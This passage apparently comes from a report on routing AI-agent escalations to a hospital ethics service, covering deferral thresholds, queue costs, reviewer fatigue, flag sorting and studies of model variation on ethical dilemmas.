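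Most of the requests may be harmless, so the 93% doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic had also reported in February 2026 that experienced users let the agent work without asking in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but interrupted it more often while it worked. Some had apparently moved from checking every step to watching for trouble.

Approval fatigue would have the opposite effect on an ethics service from alert fatigue. People tend to choose whichever response lets them get on with their work, which means dismissing a drug warning but approving an agent's request for permission. Suppose a hospital required a nurse or doctor to confirm each flag before it reached the ethics service. If confirming took one click and declining required a written reason, most flags would go through, and the confirmation step would do little to protect the ethicists.

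A phone call would probably filter better, judging by the refusal rates in the palliative care programmes, but it would take up someone's time.

### Security reports to curl

The closest comparison comes from outside medicine. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, is installed on a very large number of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, and a small group of volunteers handle reports of security flaws, and from 2019 the project paid rewards for genuine ones. Once language models could write a convincing report in seconds, people began reporting flaws that did not exist.

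Stenberg described the effect in a blog post in July 2025. About 20% of that year's reports appeared to be worthless AI output, and only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members, for half an hour to three hours per person. Even at the low end of both ranges, the team would do 30 hours of work for every real vulnerability it found.

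The curl team resembles an ethics service more closely than a doctor facing drug warnings does. The team is small, each report needs careful reading, and members feel obliged to look because any report might describe a dangerous flaw. They kept reading reports rather than ignoring them, complained of exhaustion, and then changed the terms for submitting them. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

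A hospital would have more control over escalations than the curl project had over the reports it received. Strangers sent those reports, many of them hoping for money, whereas a hospital can change its own agents' instructions or switch them off. It would have less control over agents that patients bring.

By spring 2026, Stenberg wrote, worthless reports had become less common, but the team was receiving a flood of plausible ones, many of them very good, and he was spending hours a day on them. The example hospital would face the same difficulty even if its agents never raised a false alarm, because the correct flags alone would exceed its capacity.

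## Setting the threshold for escalation

An agent that looks for value conflicts can score each case and escalate those beyond a threshold the hospital sets. If the threshold is too easy to cross, the ethics staff spend their week screening flags, and if it is too hard, patients who need an ethicist don't get one. Computer scientists study this kind of choice as "learning to defer", a family of methods for deciding which cases a model handles and which go to a human. Their experiments use photographs, exam questions and heart scans rather than ethics consultations, so the results carry over only in part, though the arithmetic is still a good place to start.

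### The fixed-cost rule

Suppose an agent can either carry on with its work or escalate the case. Let p be the probability that carrying on is right, which here means that the case does not need an ethicist. Escalating always costs the same amount of staff time. Carrying on costs nothing if it is right, and a larger amount if it is wrong. Its average cost is therefore

(1 − p) × cost of an error.

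Escalating is cheaper whenever this exceeds the cost of escalating, which means whenever

p < 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error).

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other cut-off has a lower expected loss if the agent's probabilities are accurate. The cut-off is 75% if an error is 4 times as bad as an escalation, and 95% if it is 20 times as bad.

With a cut-off of 95%, the agent escalates any case with more than a 5% chance of needing an ethicist. Among cases right at the cut-off, 19 in 20 are false alarms. A hospital that considers a missed dispute 20 times as bad as a needless flag has in effect accepted that rate.

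Inaccurate probabilities change the effective cut-off without anyone noticing. If an agent overestimates its chance of being right by ten percentage points, a cut-off of 95% works like one of 85%. The agent then keeps a case with a 10% chance of needing an ethicist, although the expected loss is 2 (10% of 20) from carrying on and only 1 from escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition.

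### Getting a model to follow the rule

A hospital cannot assume that an agent's default threshold for escalation suits the hospital's own costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models to use a 4-to-1 cost ratio, and the models followed the 75% cut-off best when they also had extra time to reason. The table shows separately how the instruction and the extra time affected the share of decisions that matched the cut-off.

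| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it was also allowed to reason. Reasoning alone did not help, because it improved the model's predictions but also made it escalate less. Each change alone helped GPT-5-mini, perhaps because OpenAI does not let users turn its reasoning off completely.

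Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation worked even better. The examples covered three kinds of task and six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The fine-tuned model also chose correctly on film recommendations, which were not among the training examples.

When the prompt gave no accuracy figure, the model tended to make one up, usually between 75% and 85%. This did the most harm at a cost ratio of 4, where the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. At a ratio of 20, any figure from 75% to 85% falls below the 95% cut-off, so a hospital agent with this habit would escalate every case. Models can evidently learn the arithmetic, but hospitals lack a trustworthy value of p for a family's disagreement over a feeding tube.

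### Adding the queue

The fixed-cost rule assigns the same penalty to an escalation whether the ethicist has no open cases or twenty. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, questions arrive one at a time and a language model answers each with some level of confidence. The system either accepts the answer or sends the question to experts, who may already have a queue. There is a penalty for a wrong answer, another for using an expert's time, and a small one for every round that each question waits in the queue.

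Saketos and colleagues prove that the best policy still has a cut-off, but the cost of escalating now includes the future waiting that one more case is expected to cause:

cut-off = 1 − (cost of expert's time + cost of extra waiting) / cost of an error.

As the queue grows, each new case causes more waiting, so the confidence cut-off falls and the system escalates less. If the harm from an error is scored at 20 and the harm from an escalation at 1, the cut-off is 95%. If a backlog raises the harm from an escalation to 5, the cut-off is 75%.

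A backlog could plausibly do this at the example hospital. The ethics service can finish 4 cases a week and people request 3.1, so a backlog shrinks by 0.9 cases a week. An extra case leaves the service one case further behind until it next clears its queue. If 17 cases are already open, the extra one makes 18, and clearing them takes on average 18 / 0.9 = 20 weeks. One escalation therefore adds 20 weeks of waiting in total, spread over that patient and everyone who arrives before the queue clears. If each week of waiting counts as a loss of 0.2, on the scale where an error counts as a loss of 20, the waiting adds 4 to the escalation's original loss of 1.

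| Cases already open | Weeks of waiting that one more case adds | Cost of escalating | Cut-off for p | Escalate if the chance of needing an ethicist is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 91% | 9% |
| 8 | 10 | 3 | 85% | 15% |
| 17 | 20 | 5 | 75% | 25% |

The penalty of 0.2 for a week's wait is invented. The calculation also counts only people's requests as future arrivals. If agents keep adding cases, the queue takes longer to clear and each escalation causes even more waiting. Saketos and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the cut-off and its effect on future queues together.

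In their experiments, the cost of waiting lowers the cut-off even before a queue forms. They set the cost of an error at 1 and of an expert's time at 0.25, which alone would give a fixed cut-off of 75%. But the experts could finish a question in only 35% of rounds, and each waiting question cost 0.03 per round. Their formula then gives a cut-off of at most about 69%, even with an empty queue.

If the threshold for escalation rose with the number of open cases, agents would send fewer requests when the ethicists were busy, as hospital staff probably do. An agent could be given the actual number of open cases, whereas staff can only guess how busy the service is.

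### Learning when the model is right

Saketos and colleagues also address the case where p is unknown. Their system starts with no estimate of how often the model is right at each level of confidence. It learns this only from the questions it escalates, because nobody checks the answers it accepts, and it must wait for an expert to reach each escalated question.

A running average can go badly wrong. If the model gets the first few questions right by luck at some level of confidence, the system starts accepting its answers at that level. It then receives no more corrections for those answers, so the mistake goes undetected.

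The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, guards against this by assuming, for each level of confidence, the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the experts' reviews so far. It then applies the best queue-aware policy as if that figure were true. With no reviews, the figure is zero, which strongly favours escalation. As reviews accumulate, the estimate usually rises towards the true accuracy and needless escalations become rarer. The cut-off still depends on the queue, so the system collects fewer reviews when the experts are busy.

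One of the tests used MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Two small Qwen models answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed was the measure of confidence. Accuracy barely changed with the level of agreement until all 20 answers matched, and even then the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

The researchers measured each method's excess cost relative to an ideal policy that knew the true accuracies from the start. On the medical questions, a method that took agreement at face value had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best version of KL-PBD. Taking agreement at face value did much less harm on two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was a better guide.

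Agreement among a model's repeated answers could be an even worse guide in ethics. A model might give the same recommendation about resuscitation 20 times in a row because its training made it favor that answer, and that consistency would not show whether the family accepts the plan.

A hospital would also get feedback slowly. Each main test ran for 100,000 questions, and the experts had time to review up to about 35,000 of them. At the 1,675 flags a year produced by one check per admission, ethics staff would take about 21 years to review that many. A hospital could learn something useful from far fewer cases, especially if it used fewer confidence levels than the 21 in these tests, but it should expect to rely on its initial guesses for a long time.

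### Reviewers who tire

The experts in this model never make mistakes. If an ethicist judges a case correctly with probability e, escalation has its own risk of error, and the fixed-cost rule becomes

p < e − (cost of escalating / cost of an error).

If an error is 20 times as bad as an escalation, the agent should escalate when its confidence is below 95% for a perfect reviewer, 85% for one who is right 90% of the time, and 65% for one who is right 70% of the time. So if reviewers get worse as they tire, the agent should escalate less as the day goes on.

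Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON on this idea. In its fatigue curve, accuracy first improves as the reviewer warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. In one example, the reviewer starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after a twentieth of the session and declines towards 70%, with the steepest fall a little over a third of the way through. Only cases sent to the reviewer cause fatigue. The reviewer does not recover during a session but starts the next one fresh.

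FALCON receives each image and the number of cases the reviewer has already handled. It learns which images to send to the reviewer through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for correct answers), while keeping the reviewer's share of the work within set limits. The tests used everyday photographs, pictures labelled by emotion, slides of colon tissue and microscope images of collagen fibres. A program simulated the reviewers by giving the correct label with the probability that the fatigue curve set for that point in the session, and a random wrong label otherwise.

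FALCON did better than four older methods on all four sets of images. Its accuracy on the everyday photographs, averaged over every possible division of work between model and reviewer, was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best older method. On the colon slides, it was 84.1%, compared with 83.2%. When the researchers trained every method on the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON led by 5 percentage points with a reviewer who tired quickly and by less than 1 with a reviewer who hardly tired.

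Zhang and colleagues also ran a test using a decline measured in real radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON again did best. But the researchers applied this decline to a simulated reviewer of colon slides, so the result does not show that FALCON helps real radiologists.

Real reviewers' reliability may not follow a standard curve. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system estimates an expert's current reliability from whether their recent answers were right. It improved accuracy with simulated experts, and it could detect a recovery after lunch.

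For an ethics service, these methods suit screening flags better than consultation itself. Someone who reads 120 flags a week might well become careless by the end of an afternoon, whereas a consultation involves several people over several days. FALCON also assumes people start each session fresh, so it leaves out exhaustion that builds up over months, which may matter more in a service run by volunteers. Mou and colleagues' approach requires finding out whether the expert was right, which ethicists rarely do.

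### What a prediction is worth when staff are short

Hospitals that use predictions to start conversations about end-of-life care have faced a similar problem. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes how Stanford's hospital medicine service has used a model to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 12 months. The service shared the estimates with the whole clinical team to prompt advance care planning, in which patients discuss the treatment they would want in future.

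Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, analysed how the way hospitals deliver care affects the net benefit of starting these conversations from a prediction. Net benefit is a standard way to combine a model's correct flags and false alarms in one number. Counted in cases found, it is

net benefit = correct flags − false alarms × r / (1 − r),

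where r is the risk above which the hospital wants to act. (Researchers usually divide the result by the number of patients.) If r is 5%, a false alarm counts for 1/19 of a correct flag. This matches the costs in the fixed-cost rule, since a false alarm wastes 1 and a correct flag avoids an error of 20 at a cost of 1.

In the earlier example of one check per admission, the agents raised 450 correct flags and 1,225 false alarms a year. Their net benefit is 450 − 1,225 / 19, or about 386 cases. That figure assumes the ethics service can take every case, but the example hospital has room for only 48 more a year. If the staff opened flags in no particular order, they would find 48 real cases after about 179 flags, including 131 false alarms. The net benefit would then be 48 − 131 / 19, or about 41 cases, roughly a tenth of the benefit with unlimited capacity.

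The comparison also suggests that money would be better spent on capacity for extra cases than on a more accurate agent. With the same staff, an agent that raised no false alarms would increase the net benefit only from 41 to 48, while doubling the capacity for extra cases would increase it to about 82. These figures leave out the time needed to screen the flags, which is small here because the staff open so few of them. A hospital that screened every flag would benefit more from improved accuracy.

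Jung and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about advance care planning, finding that its benefit depended heavily on the staff's capacity to hold the conversations. An outpatient service could recover some of the benefit lost when inpatient staff were short of time, and was likely to help patients more than spending the same resources on extra inpatient capacity. Some ethics cases could also wait, such as a family's disagreement about what to do at the patient's next crisis, though a dispute over tonight's resuscitation order could not.

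An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) likewise says that a model's usefulness depends partly on the capacity to act on its predictions, as well as on the model itself and the properties of the intervention. In the interview study *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management*, a British family doctor called predictions "another burden" for a practice that cannot respond to them. Hospitals can estimate how useful a model will be, given their capacity to act, before they switch it on. In *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, Taseen and Ethier (2021) built a decision model to compare four ways of predicting which hospital patients should trigger an alert for a discussion about the goals of their care.

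If the service can take only some of the cases, it can select them rather than take them at random. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) shows that when an expert can handle a fixed share of cases, the best policy is to send those where the expert improves most on the alternative. The policy subtracts a "shadow price" from the expert's expected performance on each case. This represents what the expert could have achieved by using that time elsewhere, so it rises when capacity is scarce.

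In ethics, ranking cases by how much difference an ethicist would make can give a different order from ranking them by the agent's uncertainty. An agent might be very unsure whether a discharge plan respects a patient's wishes, yet a nurse could settle it by asking. In Bob's case, the conflict was obvious from the documents, but the ethicist still made a large difference by talking with his son. A score that measured only the agent's uncertainty could rank the discharge plan above Bob's case.

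### Thresholds that adjust to feedback

A hospital could also start with a rough threshold and adjust it with experience. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in HetMedAgent, a system for heart patients. One specialist model reads the patient's heart ultrasound report and another reads the electrocardiogram. A general language model combines their findings into a recommendation. The system then calculates an uncertainty score from how confident the specialist models are, how much they disagree and how well its reasoning steps fit together. If the score is above a threshold, initially 0.5, a clinician reviews the case.

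After each review, the threshold rises by 0.001 if the clinician accepts the recommendation, so the system escalates slightly less, and falls by 0.001 if the clinician changes the recommendation. In a test on 613 cases, the system escalated 114 to a clinician with a fixed threshold and 97 with the adjustable one. It also separated easy cases from hard ones better with the adjustable threshold, since its accuracy on the cases it kept rose relative to its accuracy on those it escalated. No clinicians took part in the test, and the researchers used the known correct answers in place of clinicians' decisions.

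Because the steps up and down are equal, the threshold stops drifting only when clinicians change half of the escalated decisions. This 50% rate follows from Wang and colleagues' rule, though they do not present it as a target. They may not have reached it in the test, since 97 steps of 0.001 can move the threshold by at most 0.097.

Requiring half of all flags to be correct is hard to justify for an ethics service. If missing a case that needs an ethicist is 20 times as bad as making an escalation, a case with a 5% chance of needing one is worth escalating, even though many such escalations will be false alarms. Raising the threshold until half the flags were correct would remove most of the resulting work, but it would also miss an unknown number of patients who needed help. That threshold would suit a hospital that gave much more weight to its ethicists' time than to missed disputes.

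Unequal steps would correct this. If each changed decision lowered the threshold by 19 times as much as each accepted one raised it, the threshold would settle where clinicians changed 5% of escalated decisions. This still differs slightly from the fixed-cost rule, because 5% would be the average for all escalated cases, including the obvious ones, and the cases closest to the threshold would have a lower rate. A hospital that wanted a 5% rate near the threshold would have to adjust the threshold using only those cases.

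It is also unclear what would count as a changed decision in ethics. An ethicist may spend three hours with a family and leave the treatment plan unchanged, but with everyone now able to accept it. Under HetMedAgent's rule, that consultation would count as unnecessary and make the next one less likely. Approval fatigue would also make consultations less likely. If tired clinicians accepted 93% of recommendations, the rate at which Claude Code's users approve its requests, the threshold would rise steadily whether or not the recommendations were good.

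### Where ethics does not fit the formulas

All these methods need a correct answer. In the tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the correct answer was whatever a person had actually decided, so the human was right by definition. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always answer correctly. FALCON simulates reviewers who make errors, which is possible only because each image has a known label. But two competent ethicists may give different advice about the same family without either being mistaken.

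A hospital can avoid part of this problem by asking the agent only whether a case needs an ethics consultation. Nobody can label the correct answer to Robert Ruiz's request for apple brandy fumes, but a panel of ethicists could say whether the request needed a consultation, and their majority view would be good enough to estimate p. The ethicists would still disagree about some cases, and frequent disagreement would limit the precision of any threshold.

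The formulas also require an estimate of how bad an error is compared with an escalation, and nobody has measured this for missed ethics consultations. Small changes in the estimate can greatly change how many cases the agent escalates. If an error is 10 times as bad as an escalation, the agent escalates cases with more than a 10% chance of needing an ethicist. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to 2%, which is also the assumed base rate at the example hospital. If an error were any worse than that, an agent with only the base rate to go on would escalate every case.

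The time an escalation takes depends on whether the patient needs an ethicist. At the example hospital, screening a false alarm takes 15 minutes and a full consultation takes nearly 12 hours. Suppose the hospital considers a missed case as bad as losing 20 consultations, or 240 hours. If the two times are counted separately, it is worth escalating any patient with more than about a 1 in 900 chance of needing an ethicist, which could mean almost everyone. Each escalation may be worthwhile on its own, but screening all 25,000 admissions would take 6,250 hours, and the staff have about 2,400 hours a year for consultation. The queue-aware rule handles this better because it gives each hour of staff time more weight as the hours run out.

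Setting the threshold is also partly a moral judgement, because a patient receiving unwanted treatment and an ethicist losing an afternoon are different kinds of loss, and someone has to decide how many lost afternoons would be as bad as one unwanted treatment. Hospitals already make such judgements when they decide how many ethicists to employ, though they rarely have to write down a ratio. The ethics service and the people responsible for patient care should set that ratio. If a vendor sets it as a default, the hospital may never discuss it.

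### Serious conflicts when the queue is long

Many clinicians would object to any threshold that depends on the queue. A patient with a 10% chance of needing an ethicist would be escalated in a quiet week but not in a busy one, although nothing about the patient had changed. With the figures used for the example hospital, once 85 cases were open, the agent would not escalate even a case certain to need an ethicist. A long queue seems like the wrong reason not to escalate a case about whether to keep someone alive against their wishes.

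A fixed threshold would not protect these patients either, because they would wait in a queue that keeps growing. The hospital would still ration consultations, but through delay and with less control over who missed out.

The objection is much stronger against using the same error penalty for every case. A hospital could set a higher penalty for missing a serious conflict. With 17 cases open, the agent would escalate an ordinary case only if its risk were at least 25%. If the penalty were 200 instead of 20, it would escalate a serious case at a risk of 2.5%. HetMedAgent does not weight cases by clinical severity. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adjusting the threshold for severity in future work.

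The simplest protection is to exempt some categories of conflict from the threshold, so that the agent always escalates them when it recognises them. This amounts to giving unlimited weight to a failure to escalate, which avoids arguments over whether a missed resuscitation dispute should have a weight of 200 or 500. Staff can also check that the agent followed the rule. But the rule does not help if the agent fails to recognise the conflict.

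Exempt cases still take up the ethicists' time. The example hospital has room for 48 more consultations a year, so if the exempt categories added more than that, the backlog would grow without limit even if the agents escalated nothing else. The hospital would therefore need either a short list of exemptions or more staff. The service would also have to see exempt cases first, because with 17 cases open, a new case at the back of the queue would take about four and a half weeks to finish.

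## Sorting flags before they reach an ethicist

The threshold limits how many flags the agent sends, but someone still has to look at each one, and that person need not be an ethicist. Many flags will be about a missing document, a conversation that hasn't happened or a complaint that belongs to another department. A hospital could sort its flags before they reach the ethics service and send most of them elsewhere.

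This sorting process is a proposal. Hospitals already do some of the steps by hand, and researchers have tested software for others in different areas of medicine, but no one has published a trial of the whole sequence on ethics cases.

### The steps

The sorter could be software, a person or both. It starts by checking whether the flag belongs to a category that must always reach an ethicist. Any other flag goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

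1. Merge duplicates. If the hospital already has an open flag about the same dispute, the sorter adds the new report to it. It has to match the dispute and not just the patient.
2. Ask for the missing fact. The sorter asks ward staff for anything that might settle the matter, such as whether the patient has an advance directive or a surrogate.
3. Return the question to the treating clinician, who often knows about the disagreement already.
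4. Send problems that are not ethical disputes to the right service. Legal questions go to risk management, complaints to patient relations, practical family problems to social work, and uncertainty about the goals of treatment near the end of life to palliative care.
5. Pass the rest to an ethics intake person, who reads the chart, phones the ward and may settle the question with brief advice.
6. Open a full consultation.

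Hospitals commonly send problems to services other than ethics. Rebecca Volpe, who directs the ethics service at Hershey, told Relias Media that her hospital's psychiatrists do the vast majority of assessments of patients' ability to make decisions, and that the palliative care team does most consultations about end-of-life goals. If those services were weak or missing, she said, ethics would be doing "many more consults each year". A small hospital without them has fewer places to send a flag.

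In the Queensland trial, notifying clinicians did not reduce intensive care admissions, so a flag returned to a clinician should require a short answer: the matter is settled, the clinician will talk to the family by a stated time, or the clinician wants an ethicist. If the clinician doesn't answer, the flag should go to the intake person. The extra work might be tolerable. Checking each patient once per admission would produce 1,675 flags a year at the example 500-bed hospital, or about five a day. Daily checks would raise that to about 18 a day.

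### Six sample flags

These six invented flags each end at a different point.

| What the agent reports | What happens | Where the flag ends |
|---|---|---|
| A woman's sons disagree about resuscitation. Another agent reported the same dispute yesterday. | The sorter adds the report to the open flag. | Merged with the earlier flag |
| Doctors plan a feeding tube for a man with dementia, and his chart has no record of his wishes. | A nurse finds his advance directive at another hospital. It refuses tube feeding, and his doctor and daughter agree to follow it. | Missing fact found |
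| A patient has refused a biopsy. | Her doctor asks why, learns that she wants to attend a wedding first, and agrees a later date. | Treating clinician |
| A husband complains that nobody has returned his calls for three days. | Patient relations arranges a call with the doctor. | Patient relations |
| A son asks staff not to tell his mother, who can make her own decisions, that her cancer has spread. | The intake ethicist advises the doctor to ask the mother how much she wants to know. | Ethics intake |
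| A wife wants her husband's ventilator withdrawn and his brother objects. The team plans to withdraw it at noon tomorrow. | The flag skips the filter, and an ethicist calls the ward that evening. | Full consultation |

Some of these could easily go wrong. The husband may be calling because he objects to his wife's sedation, and patient relations might apologise for the delay without learning that. Any service that receives a flag needs a simple way to send it back. The feeding tube case went smoothly because everyone accepted the directive, but Bob's living will was in his file too, and it was part of the dispute.

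### Cases that should skip the filter

With so little spare capacity, the example hospital needs a short list of exempt categories. Four have a reasonable basis in existing standards or practice:

- The patient cannot make decisions and has no surrogate or advance directive. The American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics advises physicians to consult an ethics committee or a similar resource when no surrogate is available.
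- People disagree about withdrawing life support or attempting resuscitation, and staff will have to act soon. The same code advises a consultation when a disagreement about treating a patient who lacks capacity cannot be resolved. Here a delay could also make the decision irreversible.
- Staff are considering treatment that the patient refuses. Song, Topaz and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language processing to identify acute care patients*, call honouring patients' preferences a tenet of medical ethics.
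- A patient, relative or member of staff has asked for an ethicist. Every hospital in the national survey allows this, and software should not be able to refuse on the service's behalf.

These standards were written for people, so applying them to an AI filter is an inference. State law, which limited what the physicians in Bob's case could do, may add categories or deadlines.

A hospital also needs to estimate how many cases its list will produce, and estimates for patients with nobody to speak for them vary widely. Song and colleagues cite a study from 2003–04 in which 16% of patients in one public hospital's intensive care unit had no decision-making capacity, advance directive or surrogate. Their own search of 23,904 intensive care admissions in Boston found only eight clear cases, though it looked closely only at patients with several warning signs and so probably missed some. If the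 example hospital had 2,500 intensive care admissions a year, the older rate would produce 400 exempt cases and the Boston rate fewer than one. The hospital should count its own patients in this group before it promises to see them all.

### What a useful handoff contains

When a nurse calls the ethics service, the consultant can ask her what is going on. An agent's flag has to supply the answers in writing, or the intake person will spend the first quarter of an hour looking for them. At a minimum, the handoff should cover who disagrees, what they disagree about, when staff need a decision and what people have already tried. For the ventilator case, it might read:

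> The patient's wife wants the ventilator withdrawn, but his brother wants it continued. The team plans to withdraw it at noon tomorrow. The attending physician has spoken to the wife and brother separately, but nobody has met with them together. Staff have not found a document naming a surrogate.

The deadline matters most when the service has a queue, because the intake person has to know at once which cases can't wait.

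The handoff should also link each claim to its source note and name a clinician who knows the patient. It should separate what the chart records from what the agent infers. "The brother shouted at the nurse" may be in the notes, but "the brother is in denial" is a judgement that could prejudice the ethicist against him. For the same reason, the handoff should not recommend an outcome. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a format saves ethicists time, but it would include much the same information that the VA's consultants gathered at intake.

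### Finding the missing fact

How useful it is to ask for missing facts depends partly on how well software can find them. Song and colleagues tested this before hospitals had modern language models. They used 418,393 notes from intensive care patients treated between 2001 and 2012, and built vocabularies for 17 kinds of information. Terms such as "husband" or "health care proxy" indicated that a patient was less likely to be alone, while terms such as "homeless" or "cannot find family" indicated that this was more likely. Software suggested similar expressions to add to each vocabulary, and two researchers accepted or rejected them.

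The program had an average F-score of 0.83 when checked against a manual review of 300 notes. The F-score combines missed items and wrong ones into one number, and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.93 at finding that a patient had an advance directive, but only 0.4 at finding that staff had failed to identify a surrogate. The 0.4 is imprecise because few notes in the test mentioned such a failure. The difference still makes sense, because one mention of a daughter shows that she exists, while a chart that doesn't mention one may only mean that nobody asked.

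The warning signs were also much more common than the problem. About 30% of admissions had at least one social sign that the patient might have nobody to speak for them, and 81 admissions had at least four. Eight of those 81 had no evidence to the contrary, and reviewers judged that all eight patients probably had nobody. When the reviewers checked a sample of the other 73, they found that most of the patients did have someone to speak for them.

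A current language model would probably read the notes better, but it can't find a relative nobody has recorded. When the sorter finds no surrogate, it should refer the case to a nurse or social worker to look for one. If they can't find anyone either, the case belongs in the first exempt category.

### Asking instead of deferring

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested whether models ask for more information when they should. Yang and Wu showed each model a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the recorded evidence for 50 synthetic patients, which made 200 situations. In each situation, the model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of evidence or hand the case to a clinician. It was not told how much evidence remained.

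The three models, versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT, did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen requested more evidence in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence and in 50% when it had all of it. With all the evidence, Gemini requested more in 6% of cases and GPT in 2%. A sorter that behaved like Qwen would send ward staff many questions that had no answer.

Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen's questions were good. In 105 situations, they compared the item Qwen had requested with one picked at random from the remaining evidence.

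| After receiving one more item | Item Qwen chose | Random item |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 68% | 57% |
| Gave a correct diagnosis | 44% | 38% |
| Share of its diagnoses that were correct | 65% | 67% |

Qwen seemed to decide more often after getting the item it requested, but its diagnoses were no more reliable. Both increases could be due to chance. When it could only diagnose or abstain, Qwen made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask, it avoided 14 of the errors but no longer reached 43 of the correct diagnoses on its own.

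Asking whether a patient has a health care proxy is simpler than choosing the next question in a diagnosis, so an ethics sorter might do better than a diagnostic one. But it might close a flag after getting any answer at all. This would be less likely if the sorter asked a short, fixed list of questions once and closed the flag only after the clinician confirmed that the dispute was over.

### A sorter in live use

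The best evidence that a language model can sort hospital cases comes from Stanford. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that picks out surgical patients whose other illnesses call for joint care with a hospitalist, a doctor who specialises in hospital patients. The program reads the anaesthetist's assessment and the medication list for each of the next day's operations, then uses written criteria to mark the patient as appropriate, possibly appropriate or not appropriate for joint care. It adds a short explanation with evidence from the chart, and a hospitalist decides.

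The team first tried several models on 232 past operations. In routine practice, doctors had identified 55% of the patients who qualified. The team chose OpenAI's o3-mini, which identified 91%.

In live use from September 2025 to February 2026, the program sorted 6,193 operations and recommended 26% for a hospitalist's attention. Judged by the doctors' decisions, it caught 94% of suitable patients, and 58% of its recommendations were right, including 63% for patients it marked as appropriate and 23% for those it marked as possibly appropriate. But doctors recorded a decision for only 17% of operations, so its accuracy might differ for the other 83%. They also saw the program's answer before giving their own, which may have made them agree with it more often.

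Many errors came from the instructions. About a quarter of the recommendations that doctors declined were for patients who were going to intensive care or were under a surgical service that the hospitalists don't work with. The criteria didn't include those exclusions. The program also missed 19 suitable patients, but the researchers attributed only two of those misses to the model's own misreading. An ethics sorter would need equally specific rules about what each service accepts, and the hospital would have to keep correcting them.

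If the program searched every admission at the example hospital with the same error rates, the share of its flags that were correct would fall from 58% to about 7%. This is because nearly 30% of the operations with a recorded decision were suitable, while the hospital's base rate is 2%.

It would do much better as a second filter. Suppose it sorted the flags that agents raise when they check each admission once:

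| | Before sorting | After sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 450 | 423 |
| False alarms | 1,225 | about 319 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 57% |
| Hours to screen them at 15 minutes each | about 420 | about 185 |

This assumes that the sorter's mistakes are unrelated to the agents'. If both use the same model, the sorter may accept the flags that the agents got wrong, and the gain would be smaller. Even if the mistakes are unrelated, the sorter would discard flags for 27 patients a year who need an ethicist, and the 423 correct flags would still be about twice as many as the service can take. Sorting would save more than 200 hours of reading, enough for about 20 consultations. The intake person could save more time by settling some of the remaining cases with a phone call.

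### How models differ on ethical cases

If the AI only merges flags, asks questions about them and redirects them, the ethical question is left to people. The hospital would save more time if the AI could also close a flag when it judged that a dispute was minor or that one side was clearly right, but that judgement would depend on which model the hospital had bought.

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 short dilemmas, 20 of them from clinical practice, and asked whether to approve a proposed action. On average, two models gave the same answer 79% of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.55. Llama-3-8B, a small and fairly old model, approved the action in 17% of its answers, while the other four approved it in 39% to 44%. The models mostly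 rated their confidence high, with medians between 0.75 and 0.95.

These dilemmas had no answer key, so the audit shows how often models differ but not which of them is right. The median dilemma was also only 18 words long. Real charts contain much more detail, which might make the models agree more or less often.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared models with doctors on 50 longer cases. Each case offered two medically reasonable recommendations that favoured different values, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient go home. Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 US physicians answered once. The physicians were often divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the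 cases, and its answers varied no more when the physicians were divided.

No doctor answered twice, so a single doctor might be just as consistent as a model. But a hospital has many doctors, while one model would apply the same priorities to every flag. Running it repeatedly would not show which cases are contested, so a consistent answer is a poor reason to close a flag. Even without an instruction to choose, the models recommended one of the two options in about 99% of responses.

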